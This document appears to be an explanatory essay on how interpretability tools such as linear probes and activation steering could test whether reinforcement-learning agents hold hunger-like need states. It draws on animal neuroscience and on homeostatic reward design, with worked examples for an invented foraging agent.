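# Probing trained agents for representations of resource levels and need states

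## What the question is and what tools it needs

Reinforcement learning trains software agents by trial and error. An agent acts in a game, a simulation or the physical world and receives numerical rewards, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. Many agents depend on something that runs down, such as health, food or ammunition, and learn to replenish it in time. The true amount they have left is the *resource level*. Researchers can examine the neural network that controls an agent to see whether it represents that level, and whether the representation functions at all like hunger in an animal.

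An agent that eats when its food is low may have something like hunger, an internal state that grows as food runs out and makes the agent seek food by whatever means the situation offers. Or training may have only linked a low number on the screen to the action "eat". Both kinds of agent behave alike while the number stays on the screen and food is within reach. They may behave differently when the number disappears or a closed door blocks the way to the food, but a long enough list of learned links could imitate hunger in every situation that anyone thought to test. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying networks from within, makes the general point that two models with identical inputs and outputs can run on radically different computations, one robust and the other a brittle shortcut. The hunger-like state is called a *need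 state*, an internal variable that, when altered, changes which outcome the agent pursues, through different actions in different contexts.

People disagree over whether reward training alone can produce persistent motivations like those that bodily needs give animals. The disagreement is partly about words. The "reward hypothesis" equates goals and purposes with maximising expected cumulative reward, and Murphy (2024) notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that whether this is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". Behaviour alone does not settle the disagreement, since either side can explain why an agent eats before it starves.

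A similar doubt once applied to planning. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The agent behaved like a planner and did better with extra time to compute before moving, but a set of complicated learned rules of thumb might have produced the same behavior. Bush and colleagues used a probe and activation steering to study the network's internals, and both tools can also be used to study hunger.

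### Reinforcement learning in brief

OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introductory guide to reinforcement learning, defines the basic terms. At each step the agent receives an *observation*, which may show only part of the environment, and picks an action. The environment then changes and returns a *reward*, a number that rates how good or bad the situation is. Training aims for a high total reward over time, usually with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay.

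The rule that turns observations into actions is the *policy*. A neural network that implements this rule is a *policy network*. It takes in the observation as a list of numbers and outputs a probability for each available action, and the agent samples its next action from those probabilities. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it computes the probabilities from the observation, to raise the expected total reward.

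OpenAI notes that people often say "policy" in place of "agent" and describe a policy as trying to maximise reward. This shorthand is harmless in a textbook, but here it assumes an answer to the question being investigated. Reward shaped the weights during training, but the definitions don't imply that the finished network contains a representation of reward or a desire for food.

Many training methods also fit a *value function*, which predicts the future reward from a given situation onwards:

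V(s) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, starting from situation s

If γ is 0.9 and an agent will receive a reward of 1 now, 1 on each of the next two steps and nothing afterwards, the value of its situation is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. The value function can easily be mistaken for hunger. An agent close to starvation usually has little reward ahead of it, so an accurate value estimate will fall as food runs out, whether or not anything in the network works like a need.

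Between the observation and the action, the network computes a large set of intermediate numbers, its *activations*. In a *feedforward* network these depend on the current observation alone. A *recurrent* network carries some of them over from one step to the next, and the numbers it carries are its *hidden state*. Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, write the update in one line:

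hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, oₜ)

The hidden state hₜ is a function of the previous hidden state hₜ₋₁ and the current observation oₜ. Because hₜ₋₁ was computed the same way, hₜ can summarize everything the agent has observed so far, which helps when the current observation leaves out something important.

Such a summary can arise without training the recurrent weights. Wang and colleagues froze those weights at their random starting values, trained only the parts around them, and still got recall over hundreds of steps. A trace of the last meal in an agent's hidden state may therefore be a by-product of having a hidden state, rather than evidence that the agent learned to keep the trace because it was useful.

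### An invented forager and two real ones

The *example forager* is an invented agent, and its numbers are illustrative. It moves around a grid that contains a predator and patches of food and water. Its energy and water levels each range from 0 to 9 and fall by one every ten steps. Eating raises its energy level, and drinking raises its water level. A forager that starts with full energy and never eats reaches 0 energy after 90 steps.

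The environment always tracks these two resource levels and may show them to the agent. A *gauge* is the part of the observation that shows them.

Suppose two foragers have no gauge. One ate 40 steps ago, which brought its energy to 8, and it is now at 4. The other has just eaten and is at 8. If both are on the same square with the same view, a feedforward network must compute the same activations and action probabilities for them. A recurrent network can treat them differently because its hidden state may still carry information about when each last ate. With the gauge, the feedforward network can treat them differently too, but then a direct link from the gauge reading to the action is enough to explain a well-timed meal.

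A version of this puzzle has arisen with real agents. In *A computational approach to visual ecology with deep reinforcement learning*, Sokoloski, Majnik and Berens (2024) trained agents to forage in a simulated field, using an engine derived from the video game Doom. Each agent had a satiety level from 0 to 100 that drained at a constant rate, and it died at 0. The reward at every frame was the current satiety. The field contained ten classes of object, whose effects on satiety ranged from a loss of 25 points to a gain of 50. Some networks received satiety as an extra input, which is a gauge in the sense above, while others received only the camera view.

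Among the agents without a gauge, satiety did not help predict the value estimates of the feedforward networks, as expected from the argument about the two foragers. It did help predict those of the recurrent networks, so their hidden states carried some information about how full the agent was, although their inputs never included it.

Agents with a gauge often paused in front of food while their satiety was high and ate it later, so less of the meal was wasted by exceeding the satiety ceiling. Recurrent agents without a gauge did not delay eating in this way, and they wasted more food than feedforward agents did. So a network can hold information about a resource level, and use it to predict reward, without eating as one would expect an animal that feels full to eat.

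The reason for this is less clear. The estimate of satiety may have been too rough to show whether the next item would overshoot 100. The recurrent agents, which lived longer, may also have been fuller on average and had more chances to overeat; Sokoloski and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why agents wasted less on harder versions of the task. Or the part of the network that chooses actions may have made little use of the estimate. A correlation between satiety and predicted reward cannot distinguish between these explanations.

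The closest real relative of the example forager lives in ForageWorld, an environment that Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, built for studying agents the way biologists study animals. The agent has a 9-by-11 window onto a 96-by-96 grid with cows to eat, lakes to drink from and predators to avoid. It must look after four levels, and the reward depends on them directly:

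reward = 0.1 × [1 + sign(health − 5) + sign(food − 5) + sign(drink − 5) + sign(energy − 5)]

The sign function gives +1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. The agent receives a reward of 0.5 per step when all four levels are above 5, and each level below 5 reduces that reward by 0.2. Food beyond the threshold adds no immediate reward, but it delays the drop below 5.

The reward in this environment explicitly includes hunger, and the agents learned to keep their levels up, but this doesn't show what the network represents. Simmons-Edler and colleagues used linear models to read the agent's position from its hidden state. The models could decode positions as far as 50 to 100 steps into the past or future, but only when the agent's training had included an additional objective of predicting position. Even when an agent does well, a researcher may not be able to find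 in its activations the information that the reward makes useful.

### Reading activations with a probe

A *probe* is a small model, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a chosen quantity from a network's activations. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, 2016) introduced the linear classifier probe to study what each layer of a network contributes. Yonatan Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes how researchers use probes on language models, where the quantity is some linguistic property. To probe the forager, one would let it run, record its activations and true energy at every step, and then train the probe to predict the energy from the activations, leaving the agent's weights unchanged.

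Imagine that the forager's network had only three activations, and that at some moment they were 1.2, 0.9 and −0.7. Suppose the fitted probe has weights 2, 1 and −1, plus a constant of 2. Its reading is a weighted sum:

(2 × 1.2) + (1 × 0.9) + (−1 × −0.7) + 2 = 6

Suppose the forager's true energy at that moment is 6. If the readings are also close to the true energy at many other moments not used to fit the probe, then the activations carry information about energy that a weighted sum can extract. Real probes work the same way with more numbers. Bush and colleagues used a probe to predict, from 32 activations for each square of the Sokoban board, whether the agent would later step onto that square and from which side. It did far better than a probe given only the raw observation.

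An accurate probe shows that the network contains the information, but not that the network uses it. A probe could read the forager's energy perfectly from a network in which energy had no effect on the choice of action.

### Changing activations by steering

*Activation steering* goes a step further and alters the activations while the network runs. The experimenter picks a list of numbers of the same length as the activations, the *steering vector*, and adds it to them before the rest of the network does its work. In the notation of Barez and colleagues:

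h̃ = h + αv

Here h denotes the original activations, v the steering vector, α the steering strength and h̃ the resulting activations. One source for v is the probe, whose weights give a direction along which its reading rises or falls. Another common choice is the difference in mean activations, which for the forager is the mean at low energy minus the mean at high energy.

Go back to the three activations 1.2, 0.9 and −0.7, and take minus one half of the probe's weights as the steering vector: −1, −0.5 and 0.5. Adding it once (α = 1) gives 0.2, 0.4 and −0.2. The probe now reads:

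(2 × 0.2) + (1 × 0.4) + (−1 × −0.2) + 2 = 3

Only the activations have changed. The forager's true energy is still 6, and any gauge still shows 6. The arithmetic guarantees that the reading falls from 6 to 3, so the experiment tests whether the forager's behavior changes when the remaining layers turn the altered activations into action probabilities. If the forager now leaves the water patch and heads for food, something along that direction influences its actions.

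Steering of this kind works on small game-playing networks. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) applies it to an agent that had learned only to reach a goal in a grid, and makes it prefer one of two routes without changing its weights. Bush and colleagues added their probes' vectors to the Sokoban agent's activations, which made it take the longer of two paths in at least 90% of test levels, compared with roughly 30% for random vectors of similar size.

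However, a changed action is weaker evidence than it looks. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) found that steering can change a language model's answer without recreating the internal state from which the model would normally compute it. In the forager's case, the vector might only raise the probability of the action "eat". That would be another thin connection from screen to action, with the experimenter's intervention replacing the low number. A vector that acted on hunger would have to affect the forager's actions differently depending on its surroundings, turning it left when the food is to the left and sending it the long way round when the predator blocks the path.

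## Deciding in advance what would count as a need state

A steering vector that sends the forager toward food may have made it hungry, or may only have made it move left, where the food happened to be. Researchers need to decide before the experiment which results would count as hunger, because afterwards they can usually find a definition that fits whatever the agent did. Biologists have no agreed definition for them to adopt. Kanwal, Coddington and colleagues (2021), in *Internal State*, call the usual definition of an internal state "fluid and ill-defined", and Paul and Mendl (2018), in *Animal emotion*, point out that different definitions of emotion lead to different answers about which animals have emotions. Any definition of a need state will therefore be partly a choice, and others can criticize that choice more fairly if they see it before the results.

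### Three grades of evidence

A *tracked quantity* is a resource level that a probe can decode better from the agent's activations than from the current observation alone. The test compares a probe trained on the activations with one trained on the raw observation (the *observation baseline*), using moments held out from the training of both. If the example forager has no gauge but a probe can still read its energy from the hidden state, its energy is a tracked quantity.

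A *used quantity* is one that the network encodes and that changes the agent's actions when it is altered inside the network. To test for use, the experimenter has to alter the activations and compare the result with that of an equally large change in a random direction. Any reliable change in action is enough, so a forager that only slows down when its internal energy reading falls is using energy, even though few people would call this hunger.

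The third grade is the *need state*, or "drive-like variable". For this grade, the experimenter has to repeat the alteration in situations that call for different behavior and check how this affects the agent's pursuit of other things.

The grades don't form a strict hierarchy. A forager with an exact gauge cannot have a tracked energy level in this sense, because its observation already gives the level and its activations can't add to that information. It may still have a need state that depends on the gauge. Conversely, the recurrent agents of Sokoloski and colleagues carried information about their satiety but did not delay meals when they were full.

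### Measuring the effect of a shift

Call the candidate variable z, the context c and the resource r. The experimenter shifts z by a set amount δ and measures how much more often the agent obtains the resource:

Δ(r, c) = P(agent obtains r in c, with z shifted by δ) − P(agent obtains r in c, with z left alone)

Suppose the example forager has a true energy of 6, and a wall stands between it and the only food. Without intervention, it gets around the wall and eats within 30 steps in 20 of 100 runs. The experimenter then shifts z by the amount that normally separates an energy of 6 from an energy of 2, and the forager eats within 30 steps in 60 of 100 runs. The effect is 0.60 − 0.20 = +0.40.

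A single positive Δ could have several explanations. The table gives illustrative values of Δ for three steering vectors, each tested in the same four situations.

| Situation and outcome | Vector that favors the action "eat" | Vector that makes the forager more active | Vector that makes it need food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing on food: eats | +0.50 | +0.30 | +0.50 |
| Food behind a wall: eats | 0.00 | +0.25 | +0.40 |
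| Food behind a closed door: eats | 0.00 | +0.20 | +0.30 |
| Standing on water: drinks | 0.00 | +0.30 | −0.10 |

The vector for "eat" is a reflex, since it helps only where one particular action is enough. The vector for activity gets the forager past walls and doors but raises drinking as much as eating. Only the last column fits a need state for food, because the effect appears in every context where the forager can get food and does not extend to water. The small negative number for drinking is consistent with this, since a forager that walks off to find food will drink less.

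The formula counts outcomes rather than actions because a need should produce different actions in different places. This works only if the contexts differ. If the food always lay to the left, a vector for "turn left" would fill a column with positive numbers. The contexts must also leave room for a change. If a forager already eats in 98 runs out of 100, extra hunger can raise that rate very little, so the experimenter should start from a hungry forager and shift z the other way. The experimenter should choose the contexts, the starting state and the direction of the shift before running the experiment, along with the size of δ, the time limit and the smallest effect worth counting.

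The comparison with water matters because animals have circuits for general motivation. Schiffino, Siemian and colleagues (2019), in *Activation of a lateral hypothalamic-ventral tegmental circuit gates motivation*, activated one group of cells in the mouse hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain that helps regulate eating and drinking. The mice then worked harder for food pellets. Researchers who tested only food might have concluded that they had found a hunger circuit, but the same cells also affected how hard mice worked for water.

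The psychologist Clark Hull proposed that all motivation comes from one general drive, fed by hunger, thirst and other needs. Burton and Balleine (2022) recount in *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* that water deprivation could sustain habits animals had learned when short of food, and even a mild foot shock could strengthen them, but these substitutes for hunger worked only up to a point. An agent might likewise have both a general drive and a specific need, so it is better to report Δ for each resource separately than to give a single verdict.

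### Four properties of internal states

Biologists face a similar problem with animals that cannot report how they feel. *A Framework for Studying Emotions Across Phylogeny* (Anderson and Adolphs, 2014) proposes four properties for distinguishing internal states that cause behavior from reflexes, in species as distant from humans as flies. It sets aside whether the animal consciously feels anything.

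*Scalability* means that the state comes in degrees, which affect behavior. A mild threat makes an octopus camouflage itself, while a closer one makes it squirt ink and flee. *Valence* means that states come in opposed kinds, positive and negative, which in the simplest case show up as approach and withdrawal. *Persistence* means that the state outlasts whatever triggered it. Fruit flies exposed to repeated puffs of air keep running about more than usual after the puffs stop. *Generalization* means that the state carries over from one situation to another. After experimenters shook honeybees vigorously, the bees responded more pessimistically to an ambiguous smell unrelated to the shaking.

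Anderson and Adolphs call the structural side of generalization "fan in" and "fan out". Many different stimuli can cause one state, and that state has many different effects, whereas a knee-jerk has one cause and one effect.

Three of the properties are easy to test in a network. To test scalability, the experimenter varies δ and sees whether food-seeking rises gradually. To test persistence, the experimenter shifts z for a single step and observes the steps that follow. The formula measures generalization when the contexts vary.

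Valence is less useful for this purpose. In *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression*, a later survey with a longer list of criteria, Adolphs (2026) argues that reflexes already have valence and that emotions inherited it from them. So a reflex could also explain why an agent approaches food when z rises. Adolphs does not count hunger and thirst as emotions, because they are not about a stimulus in the environment, although they share some features with emotions. Anderson and Adolphs were less strict, noting that some researchers call hunger a "homeostatic emotion". Whether hunger is called an emotion does not matter here, because the criteria for a need state concern its structure.

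A state may have some of these properties without the others. *Examining affective structure in chickens*, a study of how unpleasant experiences affect hens, raises the possibility that some punishments have mild but lasting effects and others powerful but brief ones. Adolphs places bird courtship between reflexes and emotions because it is persistent and elaborately sequenced but close to all-or-none and tied to specific triggers. He concedes that where to draw the line between the two may be more a matter of convention than discovery. Because the properties can occur separately and the dividing line is uncertain, there is good reason to measure each property in an agent and publish all the measurements.

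### What hunger and thirst neurons do

Persistence needs the most careful wording of these requirements, even though it seems the most natural, since hunger continues when food is out of sight.

AgRP neurons in the hypothalamus become active when a mouse lacks energy, and switching them on makes a well-fed mouse eat. But recordings showed that these neurons fall quiet within seconds of the mouse seeing or smelling food, often before the first bite. It was therefore unclear how they could drive eating if they were silent during the meal.

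Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, used light to stimulate AgRP neurons in fed mice for an hour with no food present, then switched off the light and brought in food. On the first trial, the mice ate almost as much as they would have after a night without food. Even one minute of stimulation raised intake to 0.34 grams, against 0.14 grams without it. The effect grew with longer stimulation up to about 30 minutes, and waiting 30 minutes after stimulation to bring in food reduced it only modestly.

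The effect also extended to lever pressing. Mice that had learned to press a lever for pellets pressed it 223 times on average after an hour of stimulation, compared with 28 presses on a lever that delivered nothing, even though each pellet required more presses than the last. Something downstream of the neurons had evidently stored the hunger, which could produce both eating and working for food.

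Chen and colleagues then ran the same test on thirst. They stimulated a group of thirst-promoting neurons in four mice that had already drunk all they wanted. While the light was on, the mice licked the water spout 508 times on average, compared with 3 times for controls, and they stopped drinking when the stimulation ended. An hour of stimulation before the water arrived did not change how much they drank afterwards.

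If a need state must have effects that outlast the variable's own activity, these thirst neurons fail the requirement. It seems much more sensible to reject the requirement than to deny that thirst is a need. Thirst normally lasts because the body's continuing lack of water keeps the neurons active. Similarly, a feedforward forager's hunger could persist because its gauge kept showing a low number, even though a one-step shift in z would leave no trace. That agent has no memory of hunger, but it could pass every test in the last column of the table. Persistence after the shift is therefore worth reporting, but it should not be a condition for counting something as a need state.

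The mouse results also complicate the idea that a need is an unpleasant state that an animal tries to end. The mice did not press a lever to switch their hunger neurons off, but those that had learned with food present did press one to switch the neurons on. Mice that had learned without food rarely pressed it. Chen and colleagues conclude that the neurons make food more rewarding rather than being rewarding in themselves. Whether an agent avoids having z raised would therefore be a poor test of hunger.

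A need can also diverge from the resource level it tracks. *Thirst and Drinking Paradigms* (Armstrong and Kavouras, 2019) reports that dehydrated people drink their fill within 3 to 10 minutes, while the salt concentration of their blood may take 15 to 50 minutes to return to normal. For a while they are still short of water but no longer very thirsty. A probe that learned to predict true water levels would be slightly wrong about thirst during that interval. The best direction for reading the forager's energy may likewise differ from the best direction for changing what it seeks, so an experimenter who intervenes only along the probe's direction could miss a need.

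### Must a need work the first time?

If a need is a single variable that many behaviors draw on, it should affect behavior even the first time the agent has that need. A learned link between a low gauge and a particular action could not do this. The idea can be tested in rats using salt, because laboratory food contains plenty of it and the animals have normally never lacked it.

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, gave 12 rats at least 50 pairings of a metal lever's appearance with a squirt of 9% salt solution in the mouth, about three times as salty as seawater. The rats learned to turn away from the lever, and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall. A second lever signaled sugar water, which they liked, and a third signaled nothing. The researchers then injected the rats with drugs that made them salt-deficient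 for the first time in their lives, and the next day showed them the levers alone, with no salt.

The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared and sniffed and nibbled it, even though the salt had always tasted disgusting to them. They behaved the same as before toward the sugar lever and still ignored the lever that wasn't paired with anything. Once their salt balance recovered, they again found the salt lever much less attractive.

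One way to describe the change is a model by Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. In simplified form, the pull of a cue is

pull = r + log κ + γV

where r is the value the animal has learned, κ a factor for its present bodily state, and γV the discounted value of what comes next. Take r = −2 and V = 0 as an illustration. In the state in which the animal learned, κ is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the pull is −2. If salt deficiency raises κ to 100, its natural logarithm is about 4.6 and the pull becomes +2.6, with no change in what the animal has learned. The factor κ plays the part of z in the formula for Δ. It can't be one number that applies to every cue, though, or the third lever would have become attractive as well. It has to be specific to salt.

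This is close to an ideal result for a need state, but it concerns approach to a cue, and rats do worse when they have to work for an outcome. Robinson and Berridge contrast their finding with earlier studies in which rats newly short of salt did not take actions that would have got them salt until they had tasted it in that state.

The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine studied such cases as *incentive learning*, which means learning how good an outcome is in a given state of need. *On the origin of the reward function* describes the basic design, in which Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for food and later let one group eat its fill while the other stayed hungry. The experiment tests whether the change in appetite affects lever pressing directly or only after the rats have encountered the food again.

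Baltz, Yalcinbas and colleagues (2018), in *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making*, adapted this design to mice. They trained mice that went without food for only 2 hours a day to press one lever for access to another, which delivered sugar solution. They then lengthened the fast to 16 hours. Some of the hungrier mice received free sugar solution and others did not. The next day, all of them had five minutes with the first lever and no reward. Mice that had tasted the sugar while hungrier pressed more than before. Just putting them back in the training box did not have this effect, but letting them taste the sugar elsewhere did. The difference was modest (p = 0.03), but it agrees with earlier work on rats. In a separate group, mice that were made less hungry pressed less after tasting the sugar in that state.

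The hungrier mice had licked more at the free sugar from the outset, but hunger changed how they sought it only afterwards. Baltz and colleagues separated these effects by damping activity in the orbital frontal cortex, a region behind the eyes, during the tasting session. The mice still licked more but did not go on to press more.

Some needs depend on experience at an even more basic level. Burton and Balleine cite a finding that young rats deprived of food did not look for it unless they had previously eaten while deprived, and that the same held for water.

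If someone had applied the formula to these mice before they had tasted the sugar in the new state, Δ would have been near zero for lever pressing, and they would probably have wrongly concluded that hunger in mice is only a licking reflex. For an agent whose weights are fixed during testing, fair contexts combine familiar elements in new ways. The forager should have encountered food at low energy, and doors, but perhaps never a door in front of food at low energy. Failure with an object it never encountered at low energy is little evidence against a need state. Success would be impressive, as it was for rats with salt, though evolution may explain the rats' success, and a trained agent has only its training.

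The criteria also shouldn't require every instance of food-seeking to depend on need. Sommer, Münster and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Motivational Downshifts on Specific Pavlovian-Instrumental Transfer in Rats*, let rats eat their fill of a food and found that they pressed levers much less overall. But a cue that the rats associated with a particular food still steered them to the lever for that food. Animals that feel hunger also have habits, and an agent could similarly have a need state along with some links between cues and actions that the state doesn't affect.

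### One variable or many connections

Effects across contexts suggest a single underlying variable, but separate connections can produce the same effects. Neuroscientists face the same problem with valence. Mohanta and Tye (2025), in *Negative results positive for understanding the neural representation of valence*, contrast two arrangements. In *valence coding*, sights, smells and tastes all feed into a common representation of good and bad, which leads to approach or avoidance. In *stimulus-response* wiring, which they also call "labeled lines", each stimulus has its own channel to its own response, with no common representation.

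To count as coding valence, a neuron must respond differently to good and bad stimuli, such as sugar and bitter quinine, and the difference must not be explained by sensory features such as taste versus smell. Mohanta and Tye discuss recordings by Biane and colleagues from a part of the hippocampus that researchers had associated with fear and anxiety. Across six experiments, some neurons distinguished the stimuli, but none coded valence.

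Another of their examples is more relevant to steering. Stimulating parts of the cortical amygdala, which processes smells, reliably makes mice approach or avoid things. But recordings from the same region show separate representations of different smells, with no common code for good and bad. An experimenter who had only stimulated the region would have had good reason to think it represented valence. Mohanta and Tye suspect that most of the brain's valence processing follows the more direct route, which is fast, precise and easy to revise for one stimulus at a time.

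A single word such as "fear" can cover several separate mechanisms. Silva, Gross and Gräff (2016), in *The neural circuits of innate fear*, define fear as a central state, but they also review evidence that predators, aggressive members of the same species and painful stimuli act through parallel circuits that do not overlap. "Hunger" in an agent could likewise turn out to be two variables, one for visible food and another for exploring when no food is in sight. Each might count as a need state within its own range of contexts, which a researcher should specify.

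### Representations that describe and direct

A single representation could both record how much energy is left and set how strongly the agent seeks food, although the three grades might suggest that the network does these in two stages, in different places. The philosopher Ruth Millikan argued that the simplest representations describe a situation and direct a response at the same time. She called them *pushmi-pullyu* representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. Adolphs, who includes them in the list of criteria for emotions, compares the describing side to a map and the directing side to a blueprint.

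A number in the forager's network could be equally a description and a directive. It describes the forager's state because it goes up when energy is low, and it is a directive because it makes the forager seek food. According to Millikan, representing facts and goals separately is more sophisticated, because an animal that does so needs a further process to combine them before it can act.

The grades classify evidence about a variable, not parts of the network, so a researcher should not require separate variables for tracking and motivation before concluding that an agent has a need. Experiments may still show that a particular agent has two. For example, one direction may accurately encode energy but have no effect on behavior when steered, while steering along another changes what the agent seeks. If a single direction does both, that is no reason to doubt either role.

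### Is the definition trivial?

A skeptic can object that any competent agent passes this test. The forager's policy is π(a | o, e), the probability of action a given the observation o and the energy level e. If e makes a difference and training has gone well, lowering e makes the forager more likely to get food, whether by turning left, going round a wall or opening a door, but not more likely to drink. The energy input itself then passes the test, and "need state" is only another name for an input that a sensible policy uses.

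Many policies depend on energy and still fail, including the reflex and the general activity in the table. This only partly answers the skeptic, who was talking about competent policies, because a competent policy will behave correctly in all four situations.

Whether a network meets the definition does not follow trivially from its policy, because two networks can have exactly the same policy when only one of them meets it. In one network, the gauge feeds a single internal variable that guides everything the forager does about food. The other has a separate connection for each situation, so one connection makes the forager turn left when the gauge is low and food is on the left, and another makes it open a closed door when the gauge is low. Changing the gauge affects both networks identically. But if the experimenter leaves the gauge alone and alters activations deeper in the network, using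 a vector found with walls, the vector will also work on doors in the first network and only on walls in the second.

Anderson and Adolphs answer a similar objection, that insects are merely little robots made of interlocking reflexes. They point out that this is a claim about what is inside the animal, and that finding a central state in an insect would refute it.

The reply works only if the experimenter finds the vector in some contexts and tests it in others. A search across all the contexts at once could produce the sum of the separate connections, and that sum would pass the test in every context.

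In a borderline case, a network might copy the gauge into one activation that every later layer reads. Shifting the copy would then change food-seeking in all contexts, including new ones, so the agent would pass with very little machinery. Excluding it seems wrong, because the copy does what hunger does, if crudely, and an agent in which one number governs the pursuit of food in every situation differs from an agent with a hundred separate rules about eating. A stricter definition could require the variable to respond to other signs of need as well, such as a long time since the last meal when the gauge goes blank. Evidence of several causes and several effects would make a much better case for a single variable, as the psychologist Neal Miller argued for thirst. It is reasonable to let the simpler agent pass, while reporting that its hunger has only one cause.

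## Choosing an agent and an environment

Whether an agent's hunger has one cause or several depends partly on what its designer lets it observe. As noted earlier, a forager with an exact energy gauge cannot have a tracked energy level, and an agent that needs only food has no second resource to compare. Researchers can avoid some of these limits by training their own agents instead of studying finished ones. They can also train agents for which they already know the right answer, to check whether their tests work.

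### Showing or hiding the gauge

Hiding the energy gauge from the agent lets an experimenter test whether the agent tracks its energy from memory, but the agent may manage it badly or not at all. With a visible gauge, good management is much easier to learn, but a probe may succeed only because the network passes one of its inputs along.

Sokoloski and colleagues trained all four combinations of gauge or no gauge with a feedforward or recurrent network, three times each, on tasks that differed in how hard the food was to recognize. In the easiest, red apples were nourishing and blue ones poisonous. In the hardest, each of the ten classes of object showed photographs from a different category of CIFAR-10, a standard image collection. Recurrent agents with a gauge lived longest on every task. The gauge had little systematic effect on which objects agents picked up, so it didn't help them recognize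 food. Its main effect was the delayed eating described earlier, and agents with a gauge stood still more than twice as much as those without.

These agents also received their satiety level in a way that is convenient for probing. The camera image passed through a stack of visual layers and then three further layers, and satiety entered as one extra number at the second of those three. The visual layers did not receive this number, so a probe that read satiety from them would have to rely on the image, perhaps because an agent in a field with little food left tends to be hungry.

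The feedforward agents without a gauge make a useful comparison for the same reason. They have no memory, so their activations can reflect satiety only through hints in the scenery. But their layers transform the image, so a linear probe may find hints in their activations that it would miss in the raw pixels. A probe's accuracy on the recurrent agent is evidence of memory only to the extent that it exceeds the accuracy on these feedforward agents.

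A compromise is to blank the gauge for random stretches of training. The agent then benefits from keeping its own estimate, and it has already encountered a blank gauge before testing. The experimenter can compare the same network with and without the gauge, rather than two networks that may have learned different strategies.

### What the reward pays for

Sokoloski and colleagues describe survival as their agent's only goal, but they rewarded it at every frame with its current satiety. An agent that lives for 1,000 frames therefore earns 80,000 if its satiety averages 80, but only 20,000 if it averages 20. Because the resource level and the reward are the same number, a representation of need is hard to distinguish from a forecast of reward.

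Giving the agent a fixed reward for every step it stays alive separates the two. Energy then matters only because running out is fatal, and how early the agent has a reason to eat depends on the discount factor. Suppose the example forager receives a reward of 1 per step and will starve in 20 steps unless it eats. With γ = 0.99, living indefinitely is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, and 20 more steps are worth (1 − 0.99²⁰)/(1 − 0.99), or about 18. With γ = 0.9, the values are 10 and about 8.8. Starving therefore reduces the value by 82% with γ = 0.99 but only 12% with γ = 0.9. If a forager with γ = 0.9 ignores food until the last moment, the reason may be its discount factor rather than the absence of a need.

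The reward can also leave out the resource. Suppose the forager earns reward only for reaching a flag, and stops moving when its energy runs out. At an energy of 2, it can take up to 20 more steps, so it can reach a flag 5 steps away without eating but must eat on the way to one 50 steps away. Its energy level is the same in both cases but its need for food is different, so an experimenter can check which of the two an internal variable follows. Ammunition works similarly in a shooting game that awards points only for hits. This arrangement is probably the most informative of the three and the hardest to learn, because eating leads to reward only when the agent later reaches a flag it could not have reached without eating.

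### Rewards built from a set point

Another approach is to write the need into the reward. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, did this by giving a mathematical form to Hull's idea that animals act to reduce a drive. Each bodily level hᵢ has an ideal value, its *set point* hᵢ*. The drive D is the distance of the whole state H from the set points, and the reward is the amount by which the drive falls:

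D(H) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

reward = D(Hₜ) − D(Hₜ₊₁)

The numbers n and m determine how deviations combine. When both are 2, the drive is the ordinary straight-line distance.

If the example forager has set points of 8 for both energy and water, and its energy is now 4 and its water 5, its drive is √(4² + 3²) = 5. A meal that brings its energy to 8 reduces the drive to √(0² + 3²) = 3, so the reward is 2. If the forager had not been thirsty, the same meal would have reduced the drive from 4 to 0, for a reward of 4. If both levels had already been at 8, a bite that raised energy to 9 would have increased the drive from 0 to 1, for a reward of −1.

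In this example, thirst halves the reward for food, and Keramati and Gutkin intended such effects. When n > m > 1, food is worth more to a hungrier animal and less to one with another unmet need. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) cites behavioral studies that observed this competition between needs.

This competition complicates tests of whether a need is specific. An agent trained on this reward has a reason to consider thirst when deciding about food, even if its network represents the two needs separately. Choosing n = 2 and m = 1 makes the drive a plain sum of squares, which removes the interaction from the reward, although the two needs still compete for the forager's time. The meal then lowers the drive from 25 to 9 in a thirsty forager and from 16 to 0 in one that is not thirsty, so the reward is 16 in both cases.

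Having two needs also helps only if their levels vary independently. The example forager's energy and water both fall by one every ten steps, so if it usually eats and drinks at about the same time, a probe trained to read energy may be reading water. Starting each episode with random amounts of energy and water, or letting the two levels fall at different rates, reduces the problem.

Keramati and Gutkin proved that a policy that maximizes discounted reward of this kind also minimizes the discounted sum of deviations from the set point. The proof requires γ to be below 1. Without discounting, the rewards along a path add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, whatever happens in between. A forager whose drive goes from 5 to 3 to 0 earns 2 + 3 = 5. One whose drive goes from 5 to 9 to 0 also earns −4 + 9 = 5, although it may have come close to dying.

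In the original theory, the body's levels changed only when the agent acted, so the agent needed to reach the set point only once. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021) lets the levels drift by themselves, so the agent must keep regulating them. Its agent observes the difference between each level and its set point, rather than the level itself.

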